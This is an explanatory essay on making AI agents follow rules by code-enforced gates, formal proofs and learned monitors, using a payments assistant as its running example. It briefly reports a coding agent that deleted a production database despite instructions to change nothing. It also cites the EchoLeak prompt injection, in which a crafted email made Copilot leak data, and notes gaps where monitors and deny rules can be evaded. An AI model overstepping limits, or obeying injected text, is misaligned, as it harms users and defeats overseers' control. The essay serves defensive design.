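# Formal guarantees and behavioural constraints as grounds for reducing human oversight of AI agents

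## AI agents, the rules set for them and the people who supervise them

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools. It can send email, edit files, query a database or pay a bill, and it can take dozens of steps towards a goal without a person choosing each one. Organisations that run agents set rules for them, such as a spending limit or a ban on sending customer records outside the firm, and assign people to supervise the work. Supervision takes more time as agents do more. Whether people can safely supervise less depends largely on how the rules are enforced. Ordinary program code can make a forbidden action impossible, and a mathematical proof can sometimes establish that the code blocks the action in every case. Otherwise, compliance depends on how a trained model behaves, perhaps with a second model monitoring it.

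Current guidance recommends both technical limits and human oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists ten principles for managing agents. These include human oversight, least privilege (giving an agent only the access its task needs) and interruptibility.

### From proposal to effect

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when a program runs it in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program assembles a prompt and sends it to the model, which produces either a final answer or a request to use a tool. If the model requests a tool, the program runs it, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model produces a final answer.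 One turn of conversation can include hundreds of tool requests.

A tool is an operation that a developer offers to the model, with a name, a description and a fixed form for the inputs. A payments assistant might have `transfer(to, amount)`. To use it, the model produces structured text containing the tool's name and the two values. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own". The application's code reads the request, performs the operation and returns the result. The request is a proposed action, and it becomes an executed action only when a program performs it. Until then, the program can discard the request, change it, hold it for a person to review or pass it on.

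"Harness" is now a common name for the software around the model, though *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) finds no single definition. Some authors reserve "scaffold" for the part that developers assemble beforehand. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) counts nearly everything outside the model as harness, including what the model sees, which tools it may call, where the system stores its state and when a run stops. For thinking about rules, it is enough to define the harness more narrowly, as the ordinary software that receives the model's proposed actions and carries them out. The action boundary is the point in the harness where a proposed action takes effect in the world, and the trace is the sequence of actions that the agent has carried out. A refused action never enters the trace, although the model may learn of the refusal and propose something else.

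A check in the developer's own application cannot always stop an agent's action before it happens. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search, on its own servers, and those operations have usually finished by the time the application receives the response.

### One rule in three places

Suppose the user of a payments assistant sets this rule: send at most 500 dollars a day to any one recipient.

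The easiest way for a developer to impose the rule is to add a sentence to the model's prompt or train the model on examples of keeping to limits. To comply, the model has to recall the rule, find the day's earlier payments to the same recipient, add them up and refrain from requesting a payment that would exceed the limit. It will often manage this, but when a conversation outgrows the amount of text the model can take in, the harness replaces the history with a shorter version, which may leave out a payment made that morning. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) argues that training makes a forbidden action less likely but cannot rule it out, because the model's output is probabilistic. In the paper's example, taken from a widely used test of customer-service agents, an airline agent can cancel a flight that has already flown because the rule against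 doing so appears only in the prompt.

A developer can also have a second model, called a learned monitor, judge each proposed action before it runs. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by default uses a classifier model to review most actions that could do damage. According to Anthropic's documentation, the classifier usually sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the contents of files and web pages, so that hostile text in those places cannot reach it directly. A monitor's miss rate is the share of violating actions it lets through, and its false-block rate is the share of permitted actions it stops. Making a given monitor stricter usually lowers its miss rate and raises its false-block rate.

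The remaining place is code between the model and the bank. The harness keeps a running total for each recipient and each date. When the model proposes a transfer, the code looks up the total and tests whether

total(recipient, date) + amount ≤ 500.

If Dana has already received 250 today and the model proposes another 300, the total would be 550, which is over the limit, so the transfer does not go out. The rule depends only on the total, so it applies whether the model has an excellent reason for the payment or someone has tricked it.

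A gate is a check that allows, blocks or replaces a proposed action before it takes effect. The monitor and the running total can both serve as gates, and a product can combine gates with plain instructions, as Claude Code does. A user can type "don't push" (do not publish code changes), and the classifier will block matching actions. But it finds that request by rereading the conversation each time, so the restriction can disappear when the harness shortens the history. For "a hard guarantee", Anthropic tells users to add a deny rule, which code applies. However, the same documentation describes a setting in which commands can take forms that the rules do not match.

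### What makes a constraint structural

The running total is a structural constraint because code or system design enforces the rule whatever the model outputs. The prompt and the monitor are behavioural constraints because whether the rule holds depends on a trained model's conduct or judgement. Claude Code's classifier is also a behavioural constraint, even though it acts at the action boundary and ordinary code carries out its refusals, because a trained model decides what to refuse.

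Hong and colleagues count a guard as probabilistic if a language model generated its code or its policy, even when the resulting program runs the same way every time. That is a sensible default for code that nobody has examined, but it seems too strict as a definition. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) had language models write specifications and proofs for an agent framework, then used a conventional proof checker to accept or reject the proofs. Once the checker has accepted a proof, it no longer matters who wrote it, but someone who knows what the rule was for still needs to read the specifications.

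People also tend to confuse "deterministic" with "proved". A deterministic check gives the same answer to the same input, but that answer can be wrong every time. Suppose two transfers of 300 to Dana arrive at the same moment. The code reads a total of zero for each, before either has changed it, and approves both, so Dana receives 600. The check was deterministic and the model did not influence it, but the program did not implement the rule.

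A formal guarantee is a proof that a stated property holds in every case the stated assumptions allow. The exact statement of the property is called the specification. In this example, it says that the transfers executed to any one recipient on any one date total at most 500. The proof would probably use an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and stays true after every permitted step. The totals start at zero, and no permitted transfer can raise one above 500. Simultaneous transfers would make that second claim false unless the proof assumed, or the code ensured, that transfers go through one at a time.

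Much that such a proof does not cover must also work correctly for the guarantee to hold, and all of this makes up the trusted base. The date has to come from a reliable clock, the totals have to match what the bank did, and the agent must have no other way to pay. The last condition is complete mediation, which means that every effect the agent can cause passes through the check. Moon and Varshney call it effect exclusivity.

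A constraint can be structural without having a formal guarantee, and sandboxes are an example. A sandbox uses operating system features or a virtual machine to limit which files and network addresses a program can reach, whatever the model outputs. But Moon and Varshney describe production sandboxes as "operationally audited rather than formally verified", and they cite Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that went unnoticed for nearly a decade and let a program gain privileges it should not have had. Coverage can also be partial. The sandbox that Bolin describes applies only to the command-line tool that Codex itself provides, so tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits. Codex also includes a description of the sandbox in the model's prompt, which may prevent some attempts at blocked actions, but the sandbox's limits do not depend on that description.

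### Three strengths of assurance

Evidence that an agent keeps to a rule can cover more cases or fewer. Moon and Varshney distinguish three strengths.

*Empirical* assurance covers the cases that someone tested. A developer might run the payments assistant through 10,000 simulated days and find no breach of the cap. Strictly, this result applies only to those 10,000 days.

*Distributional* assurance is an upper bound, δ, on the probability of a violation in a case drawn from a stated population D. Tests can support such a bound if they are random draws from D. With no failures in n draws, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, or 0.03% for the 10,000 simulated days. That limit applies only to days like the simulated ones, so it does not cover a day on which a fraudster writes to the assistant. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) gives a version for learned monitors. The developer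 collects examples of violating actions and sets the monitor's threshold so that its miss rate on any one step is at most δ/H, where H is the number of steps in a task. The expected share of tasks containing a violation is then at most δ, provided that the violations met in use are statistically interchangeable with the collected examples. A monitor that blocks everything also satisfies this bound, so the bound is of little use unless the false-block rate is reported with it.

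*Universal* assurance covers every possible output. For the cap, it would mean that no sequence of proposed actions, however unlikely or ingenious, leads to an executed action that breaches it. There are far too many sequences to test, but a proof can cover them all by treating the model as a source of arbitrary proposals and showing that the harness handles each one correctly.

Moon and Varshney rank training methods as distributional at best, and only when the assumptions behind them hold. That looks generous, because a training run does not by itself provide a stated population or an error bound, so developers usually have only test results for a trained model. Moon and Varshney rank ordinary sandboxes as empirical, which fits the history of Copy Fail.

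The ranking reflects how many cases the evidence covers, not how much the property matters. Even with a universal guarantee for the cap, the assistant could still pay 499 dollars to the wrong person every day.

### Forms of human oversight

Oversight means that at least one person supervises the system and has the authority to change what it does. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts Baum and Laux's distinction between a person *in* the loop, whose contribution the process needs to produce any output, and a person *on* the loop, who stands outside the normal process and can correct or override it. Baum and Laux call only the second role "oversight". Everyday usage is wider and covers four arrangements, which differ mainly in when the person checks the system.

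Under per-action approval, a person accepts or rejects each proposed action before it runs. The payments assistant would display every transfer and wait for a decision. Hong and colleagues recommend that code trigger the approval request, because a model told to ask first may fail to do so. The decision still depends on human attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of such prompts.

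With plan approval, the user makes the decision before the assistant starts to act. For example, the assistant proposes to pay this month's invoices from six regular suppliers, the user agrees, and the assistant makes the payments without asking again. This takes far less of the user's time than approving each payment, but the user sees less of what the assistant does. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) observes that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in one call, such as a misplaced digit in an amount, while someone who sees every call may overlook the one that matters among hundreds.

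Escalation lets routine actions proceed and sends doubtful ones to a person. Claude Code, for example, brings back permission prompts after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. Whether escalation is structural or behavioural depends on what identifies the doubtful cases. It is structural if the harness refers every payment above 200 dollars to the user, and behavioural if a monitor or the agent itself has to notice that something looks odd.

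In an audit, a reviewer reads the trace, or a sample of it, after the agent has acted and corrects what can still be corrected. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, call for tamper-evident logs at every stage of an agent's work so that the reviewer can rely on the record. An audit can reveal a pattern that no single approval would show, such as a slow drift of payments towards one new supplier, but it cannot reverse a transfer that has cleared. Any arrangement that involves the person too late has the same limit. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* describes a request for permission after an irreversible step as notification rather than control.

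### An assistant under six rules

The payments assistant comes from Ray, who gives it two tools, `send_email(to, body)` and `transfer(to, amount)`, and rules similar to the first three below. The rule about confirmations is adapted from another of Ray's examples.

1. No personal data goes to a recipient who is not on the approved list.
2. No recipient gets more than 500 dollars in a day.
3. After the user revokes access, the assistant sends nothing.
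4. A confirmation eventually follows every payment.
5. Text in incoming mail never chooses a payee.
6. The assistant acts as the user would want.

In the rule on revocation, "sends nothing" covers money as well as mail. The rule applies to when an action takes effect, so a transfer that the model proposed before the revocation must not go out after it. The rule on confirmations sets no deadline, so a payment that lacks its confirmation tonight may still get one tomorrow.

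The rule about incoming mail addresses prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions contained in text it was supposed to treat only as data. Qi and colleagues describe EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that allowed a specially written email to expose sensitive data without any action by the user. Microsoft has since fixed it. Two transfers by the payments assistant can have the same payee, amount and time but differ in whether they break the rule, depending on whether the choice of payee came from the user or from an email. Honest invoices complicate this distinction further, because they arrive by mail and contain the account number that the user wants paid.

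The last of the six rules is the reason for having an assistant, and it is also the least definite. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* gives the example of "Handle my travel", a request that leaves open how much the agent may spend, which airports are acceptable and whether it may buy a non-refundable ticket. Similarly, the user who asks the assistant to pay the electricity bill has not told it what to do if the bill is three times the usual amount.

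## Which rules a check before each action can enforce

A gate can enforce only some of the six rules for the payments assistant. When the model proposes an action, the gate can use the trace so far, the proposal and any facts the harness can look up. It has no information about what the assistant will do next, and it cannot reverse a transfer that has gone out. Between 1985 and 2006, computer scientists worked out what limits like these imply for ordinary programs. In July 2026, Ray extended their results to agents whose actions are irreversible.

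### Safety and liveness

In this theory, a rule is the set of traces that obey it. Traces can be infinite, because an assistant has no fixed last action and because "eventually" means little if a trace can stop at any moment. A run that ends can be made infinite by adding endless steps that do nothing.

A *prefix* is the part of a trace up to some action. A prefix is *bad* if every continuation of it breaks the rule, and good otherwise. For example, a prefix in which Dana receives 600 dollars in one day is bad for the daily cap of 500 dollars, because the transfers have already exceeded the cap and no later action can change that.

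Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave the definitions that later work builds on. A rule is a *safety property* if every trace that breaks it has a bad prefix. Write P for the set of traces that obey the rule and x[..n] for the first n actions of a trace x. Then P is a safety property if

for every x not in P, there is an n such that x[..n] followed by y is not in P, for every continuation y.

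A violation of a safety property happens at an identifiable point, and nothing afterwards can repair it. "Safety" is a technical term here and is unrelated to danger, so serving a queue in order of arrival is also a safety property.

A *liveness property* is a rule with no bad prefixes, meaning that any trace so far can still continue in a way that obeys the rule. An example is the rule that a confirmation eventually follows every payment, because it sets no deadline. A trace can break this rule only by going on forever after a payment without a confirmation, so an observer can never declare a violation.

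Many everyday rules combine a safety property with a liveness property. "Pay the rent before buying anything else" forbids other purchases before the rent is paid, which is a safety property, and requires the assistant to pay it eventually, which is a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider proved that every rule splits in this way. Let S be the set of traces with no bad prefix, and let L be the set of traces that obey the rule or have a bad prefix. A trace in both sets has no bad prefix, so it must obey the rule. S is a safety property by construction. L is a liveness property because any prefix that isn't bad has a continuation that obeys the rule, and every continuation of a bad prefix is in L.

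The split is useful in practice because a developer can use a gate to enforce the safety half of a rule and look for another way to secure the liveness half. A proof of the safety half uses an invariant, while a proof of the liveness half usually identifies a quantity that keeps falling but cannot fall forever, such as the number of steps left before the rent is paid.

### Halting a program and holding its actions back

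Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, asked which rules a monitor can enforce if it can only observe a program's steps and terminate the program before a step that would break the rule. Firewalls and the access checks in operating systems are monitors of this kind. The monitor observes a single run, so whether a run breaks the rule has to depend on that run alone. This excludes rules about information flow, which depend on what would have happened in other runs. The monitor also cannot see future steps, so it cannot allow a step that breaks the rule even if later steps might make the run acceptable, because the program might stop right there. Finally, the monitor has to reject a run after a finite number of steps if it rejects it at all. A rule that meets all these conditions is a safety property, so such a monitor can enforce only safety properties.

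One of Schneider's examples resembles the rule about confirmations. A monitor can ensure that once a customer has paid, the seller takes no action except to deliver the service, but it cannot ensure delivery because the seller can stop acting.

"Confirm every payment within 24 hours" is a safety property, because a violation is definite once the 24 hours are over. But a monitor that blocks actions cannot enforce this rule, because it cannot stop time from passing. Schneider makes this point about a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a shared resource. If the rule counts the program's own steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it by halting the program. The developer of the payments assistant can make a similar change by having a gate enforce "make no new payment while an earlier one lacks its confirmation". This does not guarantee that any payment will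 be confirmed, but it limits the number of unconfirmed payments to one.

The set of safety properties is therefore larger than the set of rules such a monitor can enforce. It also includes rules whose violations no computer can recognise. Later work added a condition to exclude these, but *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) found that even the reduced set includes some rules that no monitor can enforce.

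A monitor can enforce more rules if it can also suppress a program's actions and insert them again later. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies such monitors, called *edit automata*. The monitor reports to the program that each action has succeeded without executing it, then releases the whole suppressed sequence once it becomes valid, much as databases treat transactions. For the payments assistant, the monitor would hold each payment until the model proposed the confirmation and then release both, so a payment without a confirmation would never go out.

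Ligatti and colleagues proved that edit automata can enforce what they call renewal properties, provided that a program can decide whether any finite sequence of actions obeys the rule, and that doing nothing obeys it. A rule is a renewal property if an infinite sequence obeys it exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes do. Renewal properties include every safety property and some liveness properties.

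Whether the confirmation rule qualifies depends on whether one confirmation may cover all earlier payments, which the rule's wording leaves open. If it may, the rule is a renewal property. Suppose instead that each payment needs its own confirmation, and the assistant proposes the sequence pay A, pay B, confirm A, pay C, confirm B, pay D, confirm C, and so on. Every payment is eventually confirmed, so the sequence obeys the rule. But after the first payment, at least one payment is always waiting for confirmation, so a monitor that has to reproduce the sequence exactly would hold everything back forever. Ligatti and colleagues give the same pattern for programs that open and close several files or other resources.

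Holding actions back also requires that nobody outside the system can tell that the actions haven't happened yet. As Ligatti and colleagues point out, a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the reply and then decide whether to send the email. The same problem arises with a payment if the confirmation has to include the bank's reference number, which does not exist until the bank has made the transfer.

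### Gates for actions that nobody can undo

Ray's model fits an agent of this kind more closely. In it, a gate must decide on each proposed action before the next one arrives. The decision depends on the proposal, the actions already executed and a fixed list of yes-or-no facts, called predicates. The theorem assumes that the harness can evaluate these predicates without error. That assumption is reasonable for "the recipient is on the approved list" but not for "the message contains personal data", which only a fallible judge can evaluate.

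A good gate has to satisfy two requirements.

- *Soundness*: whatever the model proposes, the executed trace obeys the rule.
- *Transparency*: if the proposals already obey the rule, the gate executes each of them unchanged and without delay.

Either requirement is easy to meet alone, since a gate that blocks everything is sound for the daily cap and one that allows everything is transparent. Transparency in this sense also rules out holding a payment until later, as an edit automaton does.

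By Ray's theorem, a gate can enforce a rule both soundly and transparently if and only if the rule is a safety property and the gate can correctly determine, for any finite sequence of actions, whether it is a good prefix. The theorem assumes that the predicates are fixed and that at least one trace obeys the rule. It covers gates that are deterministic machines with a finite set of control states, a fixed number of stored data values, and counters, including a separate counter for each recipient if the rule needs one. Ray also gives a version for any gate that a computer can run, where the second condition is that some program can decide whether a prefix is good.

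The proof that these conditions suffice shows how to build the gate. The gate starts with the empty trace, which is good because some trace obeys the rule. For each proposed action, it tests whether the executed trace plus that action is still good, and executes the action only if it is. A blocked action leaves the trace unchanged, so the executed trace never acquires a bad prefix. If the rule is a safety property, the executed trace therefore obeys it. If the sequence of proposed actions already obeys the rule, all its prefixes are good and the gate never blocks.

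Conversely, a gate can be sound and transparent only if its rule is a safety property. Suppose a gate is sound and transparent for a rule that is not one. Then some trace x breaks the rule although every prefix of x is good. If the model proposes the actions of x one by one, the sequence up to each action t is also the beginning of some trace that obeys the rule. Transparency requires the gate to allow action t in that other trace, and the gate receives the same input in both cases, so it also allows action t in x. The gate therefore executes all of x and breaks the rule, which contradicts soundness. A sound and transparent gate also recognises good prefixes, because it lets the whole of a finite sequence through if and only if the sequence is good.

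Ray defines a sound gate as one that never executes a bad prefix. For safety properties, this is equivalent to obeying the rule, but a liveness property has no bad prefixes, so even a gate that allowed every action would count as sound. The second half of the theorem therefore needs the stronger definition given above, in which an infinite executed trace must obey the rule.

The confirmation rule illustrates this argument. When the model proposes a payment, a transparent gate has to execute it, because the model may propose the confirmation next and the trace would then satisfy the rule. But the assistant may instead read mail forever and never send the confirmation. The rule is then broken, even though the gate never had a reason to block any action.

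Ray shows that a gate cannot enforce any more rules if it can also substitute one action for another, decide at random, or send blocked actions to a person who is assumed always to return a safe action. The theorem does not cover an approver who makes mistakes. When a payment needs approval, neither a person nor the code can determine whether a confirmation will follow. Either could check later for payments without a confirmation and send the missing ones, but that happens after the payment, so it cannot be a condition for allowing it.

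### A daily cap, transfer by transfer

The 500-dollar cap is a safety property whose good prefixes are easy to recognise. Suppose the assistant proposes four transfers to Dana on the same day.

| Proposed transfer | Total before | Total if executed | Decision | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 200 | allow | 200 |
| 250 | 200 | 450 | allow | 450 |
| 100 | 450 | 550 | block | 450 |
| 50 | 450 | 500 | allow | 500 |

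The gate blocks the 100 because executing it would turn the good prefix 200, 250 into the bad prefix 200, 250, 100. The total stays at 450, so the gate allows the 50. After that, it blocks every further transfer to Dana until the next day.

Whether the gate allows the 50 depends on whether it counts attempts or completed effects, which Ferrando (2026) distinguishes in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*. If a monitor's rule is "never attempt to exceed the cap", the proposal of 100 violates it. The attempt cannot be undone, so the monitor would stay in a state of violation, and a harness that blocks whenever there is a violation would block the 50 as well. A developer may want an assistant to stop after any attempted breach, but the later refusals would then not show that the later requests were unsafe. Ferrando considers resetting the monitor after each refusal a poor remedy because it could erase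 history that still matters, such as the user having revoked access.

Ferrando also sets out the conditions under which such a gate prevents violations. Two of these are complete mediation and handling transfers one at a time, which means that checking the total and releasing the money must form a single step that nothing can interrupt. An accurate log of the order of events does not ensure this. The gate must also reject every transfer that would break the rule, and no transfer may go out if the gate rejects it or fails.

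The gate only has to store the running total for each pair of recipient and date, not the list of past transfers. Storage grows with the number of pairs, but looking up one total stays fast. The totals do not need to be reset at midnight, because Dana's transfers tomorrow belong to a new pair. Amounts must not be negative, however. If the gate added a "transfer" of −300 to the total, Dana could receive 800 dollars on a day for which the gate's total is 500.

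The harness also has to attach the date itself, from a clock that the agent cannot influence. If the model supplied the date as an input to the transfer tool, it could put tomorrow's date on today's transfer, and the gate would start from a total of zero and pass another 500 dollars. Ray's theorem covers only whether the gate enforces the cap for the dates it receives, and Ray treats the clock as a trusted component that supplies the real ones. Even with the correct date, the assistant can send Dana 500 dollars at 23:59 and another 500 two minutes later, which the rule's author may not have intended.

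The revocation rule needs even less state. It uses a single flag that starts off and turns on when the user revokes access, and the gate blocks all mail and transfers while the flag is on. Schneider draws an almost identical two-state machine for the rule that a program may send no messages after it has read a file. Schneider also shows that several monitors in a row enforce all their rules together, so a developer can write and check the cap and the revocation rule separately. With gates that block single actions, the total for Dana must go up only when a transfer is sent. If the cap's gate adds the amount and the revocation gate then blocks the transfer, the total is too high.

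### Predicting a violation and stopping one

No method can tell for every program, before it runs, whether it will ever break a given rule, although inspecting an agent in advance would be more convenient than checking each action. Rice's theorem, from 1953, states that no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

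No method can always predict whether a program will break the cap. For any program Q that makes no payments, one can write a new program that runs Q and then transfers 600 dollars to Dana if Q finishes. The new program breaks the cap exactly when Q finishes. A method that could always predict a breach could therefore predict, for every program, whether it finishes, which Turing proved impossible in 1936.

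When the same program runs behind a gate, it proposes a transfer only if Q finishes. The gate then checks the proposed 600 dollars, finds that 0 + 600 is more than 500, and blocks the transfer. This enforces the cap without anyone knowing in advance whether Q will finish, because the gate only has to add the proposed amount to a finite list of earlier transfers and compare the total with the cap.

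Hamlen and colleagues state that a check made before a program runs can enforce exactly those properties of programs that an algorithm can decide. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program will stay under the cap, but a gate that checks each action can enforce the cap.

Rice's theorem only rules out a method that correctly determines what software will do for every program. Proofs about particular programs are common, and a checker can also reject some harmless programs to be sure of catching the harmful ones, as type checkers for programming languages do. The theorem does not apply to a language model that produces one reply of limited length, because that is a finite computation that someone could in principle check for every input, although the number of inputs is an obstacle. It is more relevant to an agent that can write programs and run them for as long as it likes. For the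 cap, it makes sense to prove the gate correct, since it is a small program written for this one purpose.

### Whether a rule can ever block anything

Rules can also contain mistakes. Suppose a developer writes a rule that blocks a transfer if it would bring the day's total above 500, but mistakenly also requires the total to be below 50. No transfer meets both conditions, so the rule never blocks anything. A proof that the harness enforces this rule would be correct but worthless. A tool that automatically finds such empty rules would be valuable. It would have to decide whether a given set of rules forbids at least one sequence of actions.

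Ray proves that no tool can always do this if the rule language is rich enough. Two counters are sufficient, provided that the rules can increase them, decrease them and test whether they are zero. The proof relies on a classic result that a machine with just two such counters, a Minsky machine, can carry out any computation. For any program of such a machine, one can write a set of rules in which each action called "tick" advances the program by one step and the trace becomes bad if the program reaches its end. The rules then forbid some sequence of actions exactly when the program finishes, and no algorithm can decide that for all programs. (A further action, "safe", leaves the computation for good, so there is always some trace that obeys the rules.)

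A gate could still enforce these rules easily. At each tick it would update a counter, move to the next instruction and check whether it had reached the end. So a gate can correctly enforce some rule sets at every step even though no general method can determine whether they forbid anything.

A more limited rule language makes the question decidable, meaning that an algorithm can always determine whether the rules forbid anything. Ray describes a fragment in which counters can only go up, each test compares one counter (or that counter plus the proposed amount) with a fixed number, and a rule about one recipient uses only that recipient's counters. Separate rules may not refer to each other's state. For this fragment, the problem is in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input. Analysing the rules may still take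 exponential time in the worst case, but the check on each action still takes little computation.

The algorithm has to handle infinitely many possible amounts and recipients, but Ray reduces the problem to a finite search. With a cap of 500, all totals above 500 are equivalent, because the counter never decreases and every later test gives the same result. The analysis can therefore record them all as 501, which leaves 502 possible values, from 0 to 501. Recipients do not affect each other, so if some sequence of actions breaks the cap for Dana, the transfers to Dana alone also break it, and the analysis needs to examine only one recipient. Ray supplements the written proof with a program that exhaustively compares the reduced counters with the full ones for caps up to three and tests combinations of rules on traces of up to five actions.

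The fragment covers the daily cap, the revocation rule, hourly call limits, overall quotas and login requirements. Some other ordinary rules fall outside it. "Refunds to a customer may never exceed that customer's payments" compares two counters. If a language allows such comparisons freely, two rising counters can simulate one that also falls, because their difference shrinks whenever the smaller one grows, and testing whether they are equal is a test for zero. A cap on any 24-hour period, which would close the gap at midnight, is also outside the fragment as it stands, because it needs a total that drops as old payments expire. A rule outside the fragment is not necessarily undecidable, and a gate can enforce both of these. But Ray's result does not guarantee that an automatic check will find a mistake in them, so the developer has to test them on examples or prove separately that they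 block what they should.

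## Checkable and uncheckable properties

"Never send an email larger than 10 megabytes" and "never send an email that would upset the recipient" have the same logical form. Both are safety properties, because a violation is final once the email is sent. A gate can enforce the size limit because the harness can measure a message before sending it, but no code can reliably compute whether a message will upset someone. Ray's theorem on gates assumes that code can evaluate the terms in a rule, so a developer also has to check that assumption before promising a guarantee.

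### Records, estimates and judgements

Some terms refer to facts a system already holds. A transfer tool receives the amount and the recipient as inputs, and a database records who owns a ticket and whether a customer has logged in. Code only has to look these up and compare them. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026), a paper on in-car assistants, gives the rule that the car should close every window more than 20% open when the air conditioning goes on. The software reads each window's position, compares it with 20% and, if it is higher, issues the command to close the window. If the software cannot validate the inputs for a rule's command, the rule becomes advisory.

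The fact that a check relies on should also come from somewhere other than the model. In one of Hong and colleagues' tests, an airline agent's cancellation tool took only a ticket number. To check that the customer owned the ticket, they added an input for the customer's ID, which the model fills in. The code correctly compares this ID with the ticket owner's, but a model that entered the owner's ID while serving somebody else would pass the check. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a gate that avoids this problem by taking facts only from tool results and the user's messages. A harness that has the logged-in customer's ID can also attach it directly.

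Whether a text contains personal data is harder to check, because code can only estimate it. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, treats "Remove SSN and names" as a concrete rule that pattern matching can enforce. This works fairly well for US Social Security numbers written in the usual format of three, two and four digits, but the pattern also catches order numbers in that format and misses Social Security numbers spelled out in words. Names are harder to match because some, such as Rose and May, are also ordinary words. A phrase with no name, such as "the patient in room 12", may also identify someone. A gate can guarantee that no text matching the pattern goes out, but this doesn't guarantee that no personal data does.

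Other terms require judgement about meaning or intent, such as whether a reply is honest or whether the user wanted a particular purchase. *Sapien* (2026), which describes a policy engine for agents, gives the example of summarising a file of notes and emailing the summary to Alice. Code can ensure that the agent reads only that file and sends a single email, to Alice's address. Checking that the summary is faithful requires understanding both texts, so the engine can use a language model for that one check. The model's answer can block the email but cannot loosen the coded limits. If the answer is wrong, Alice may receive a bad summary, but the email cannot go to anyone else.

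Moon and Varshney restrict their proofs to properties that they can define using the proposed action, the resulting event and the state of the system, which excludes truthfulness and deception. They argue that the worst failures of agents, such as destroyed databases and irreversible payments, all require an action that crosses the boundary where the proof applies. The argument is convincing for harm done through tools but much weaker for harm done through conversation. Baracaldo describes a coding agent that deleted a production database despite clear instructions to change nothing, and conversations with language models that drew some users into delusions that endangered lives. Ordinary access control could have prevented the deletion, and Baracaldo calls relying on a prompt in such a case "Pretty Please" enforcement. A gate on tool calls would not have protected the deluded users, because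 the harm came from the text itself.

### What agent benchmarks require

Code can check a requirement only if someone has stated it. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks that test the security or safety of tool-using agents, found in a search covering January 2022 to March 2026. They recorded what each benchmark requires of the agent and whether anyone could verify compliance from the agent's actions. They also distinguished general-purpose agents, which take on open-ended tasks with broad tools, from domain-specific agents, which have a fixed range of tasks and only the tools for those tasks.

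| What the benchmark states | General-purpose agents | Domain-specific agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No requirement | 38 | 11 | 49 (61%) |
| Only goals with undefined terms | 14 | 5 | 19 (24%) |
| Verifiable rules for the agent | 0 | 5 | 5 (6%) |
| Verifiable rules for single tasks | 1 | 1 | 2 (3%) |
| Too little information to classify | 2 | 3 | 5 (6%) |
| All benchmarks | 55 | 25 | 80 |

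One benchmark prohibits the agent from fulfilling "anything unsafe" without defining "unsafe". Another requires the agent to refuse to help forge a passport, but the agent is never told that safety takes priority over the user's request. These unstated rules also differ between benchmarks. One requires the agent to ask permission every time it shares private information, while another requires it to judge whether sharing is appropriate in the social setting.

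Hong and colleagues considered writing the missing rules for 20 of the domain-specific benchmarks by working backwards from the expected answers. They decided against it because the answers often conflicted. In one task from a benchmark for sales software, the agent should refuse, on privacy grounds, to say whether a sales lead is qualified, but in another task it should answer an almost identical question.

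These figures describe only what researchers wrote down, and companies that deploy agents may have much more definite rules. But the figures suggest that a low violation count on a typical safety benchmark is weak evidence that an agent follows any particular rule, because most of these benchmarks don't specify any rules.

### Rules that code can enforce in three domains

In a second study, Hong and colleagues examined three policies requirement by requirement. One comes from the airline section of *τ²-Bench* (2025), which tests customer-service agents with simulated customers. Another comes from CAR-bench, a test of in-car voice assistants. The last is a policy that they created for MedAgentBench, a test of assistants for electronic medical records that had no safety policy of its own. They counted a requirement as enforceable if at least one of six kinds of check could plausibly enforce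 it:

- *API validation* compares a tool's inputs with records before the tool runs. For example, the ticket must belong to the customer who wants to cancel it.
- *Schema constraints* reject output in the wrong form, such as anything that is neither a valid tool request nor a message to the customer.
- *Temporal logic* restricts the order of actions. No other tool works until the customer's login has succeeded.
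- *Information-flow control* restricts where data can go, for instance by keeping other passengers' details from reaching the agent.
- *User confirmation* makes code, rather than the model, ask the customer to approve a cancellation.
- *Response templates* replace the model's wording with a fixed text, such as a standard summary after a cancellation.

The count excludes sentences that only give information, requirements that the agent's behaviour cannot fulfil, and a few rules that the medical assistant's tools made meaningless. Of the remaining 126 requirements, 93 (74%) were enforceable.

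| Policy | Requirements in scope | Enforceable by code | Share | Share of enforceable rules that API validation covers alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 51 | 42 | 82% | 81% |
| In-car assistant | 18 | 17 | 94% | 65% |
| Medical records | 57 | 34 | 60% | 47% |

Most of these checks take little effort. API validation, schema constraints, user confirmation and response templates together cover 95% of the enforceable requirements. Only five rules, all in the medical policy, need temporal logic or information-flow control, and even those are simple.

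The uncheckable requirements fall into four groups. The first concerns persona and style, such as a medical assistant staying neutral. The second forbids fabrication, such as the airline agent giving information that did not come from the customer or a tool. The third prescribes a procedure, such as collecting a customer's details before asking about the trip. A gate cannot check this order because the steps are turns in a conversation. If each step were a tool call, the rule would be as easy to enforce as the one on logging in. The fourth requires common sense, for instance to decide whether a customer has explicitly requested compensation.

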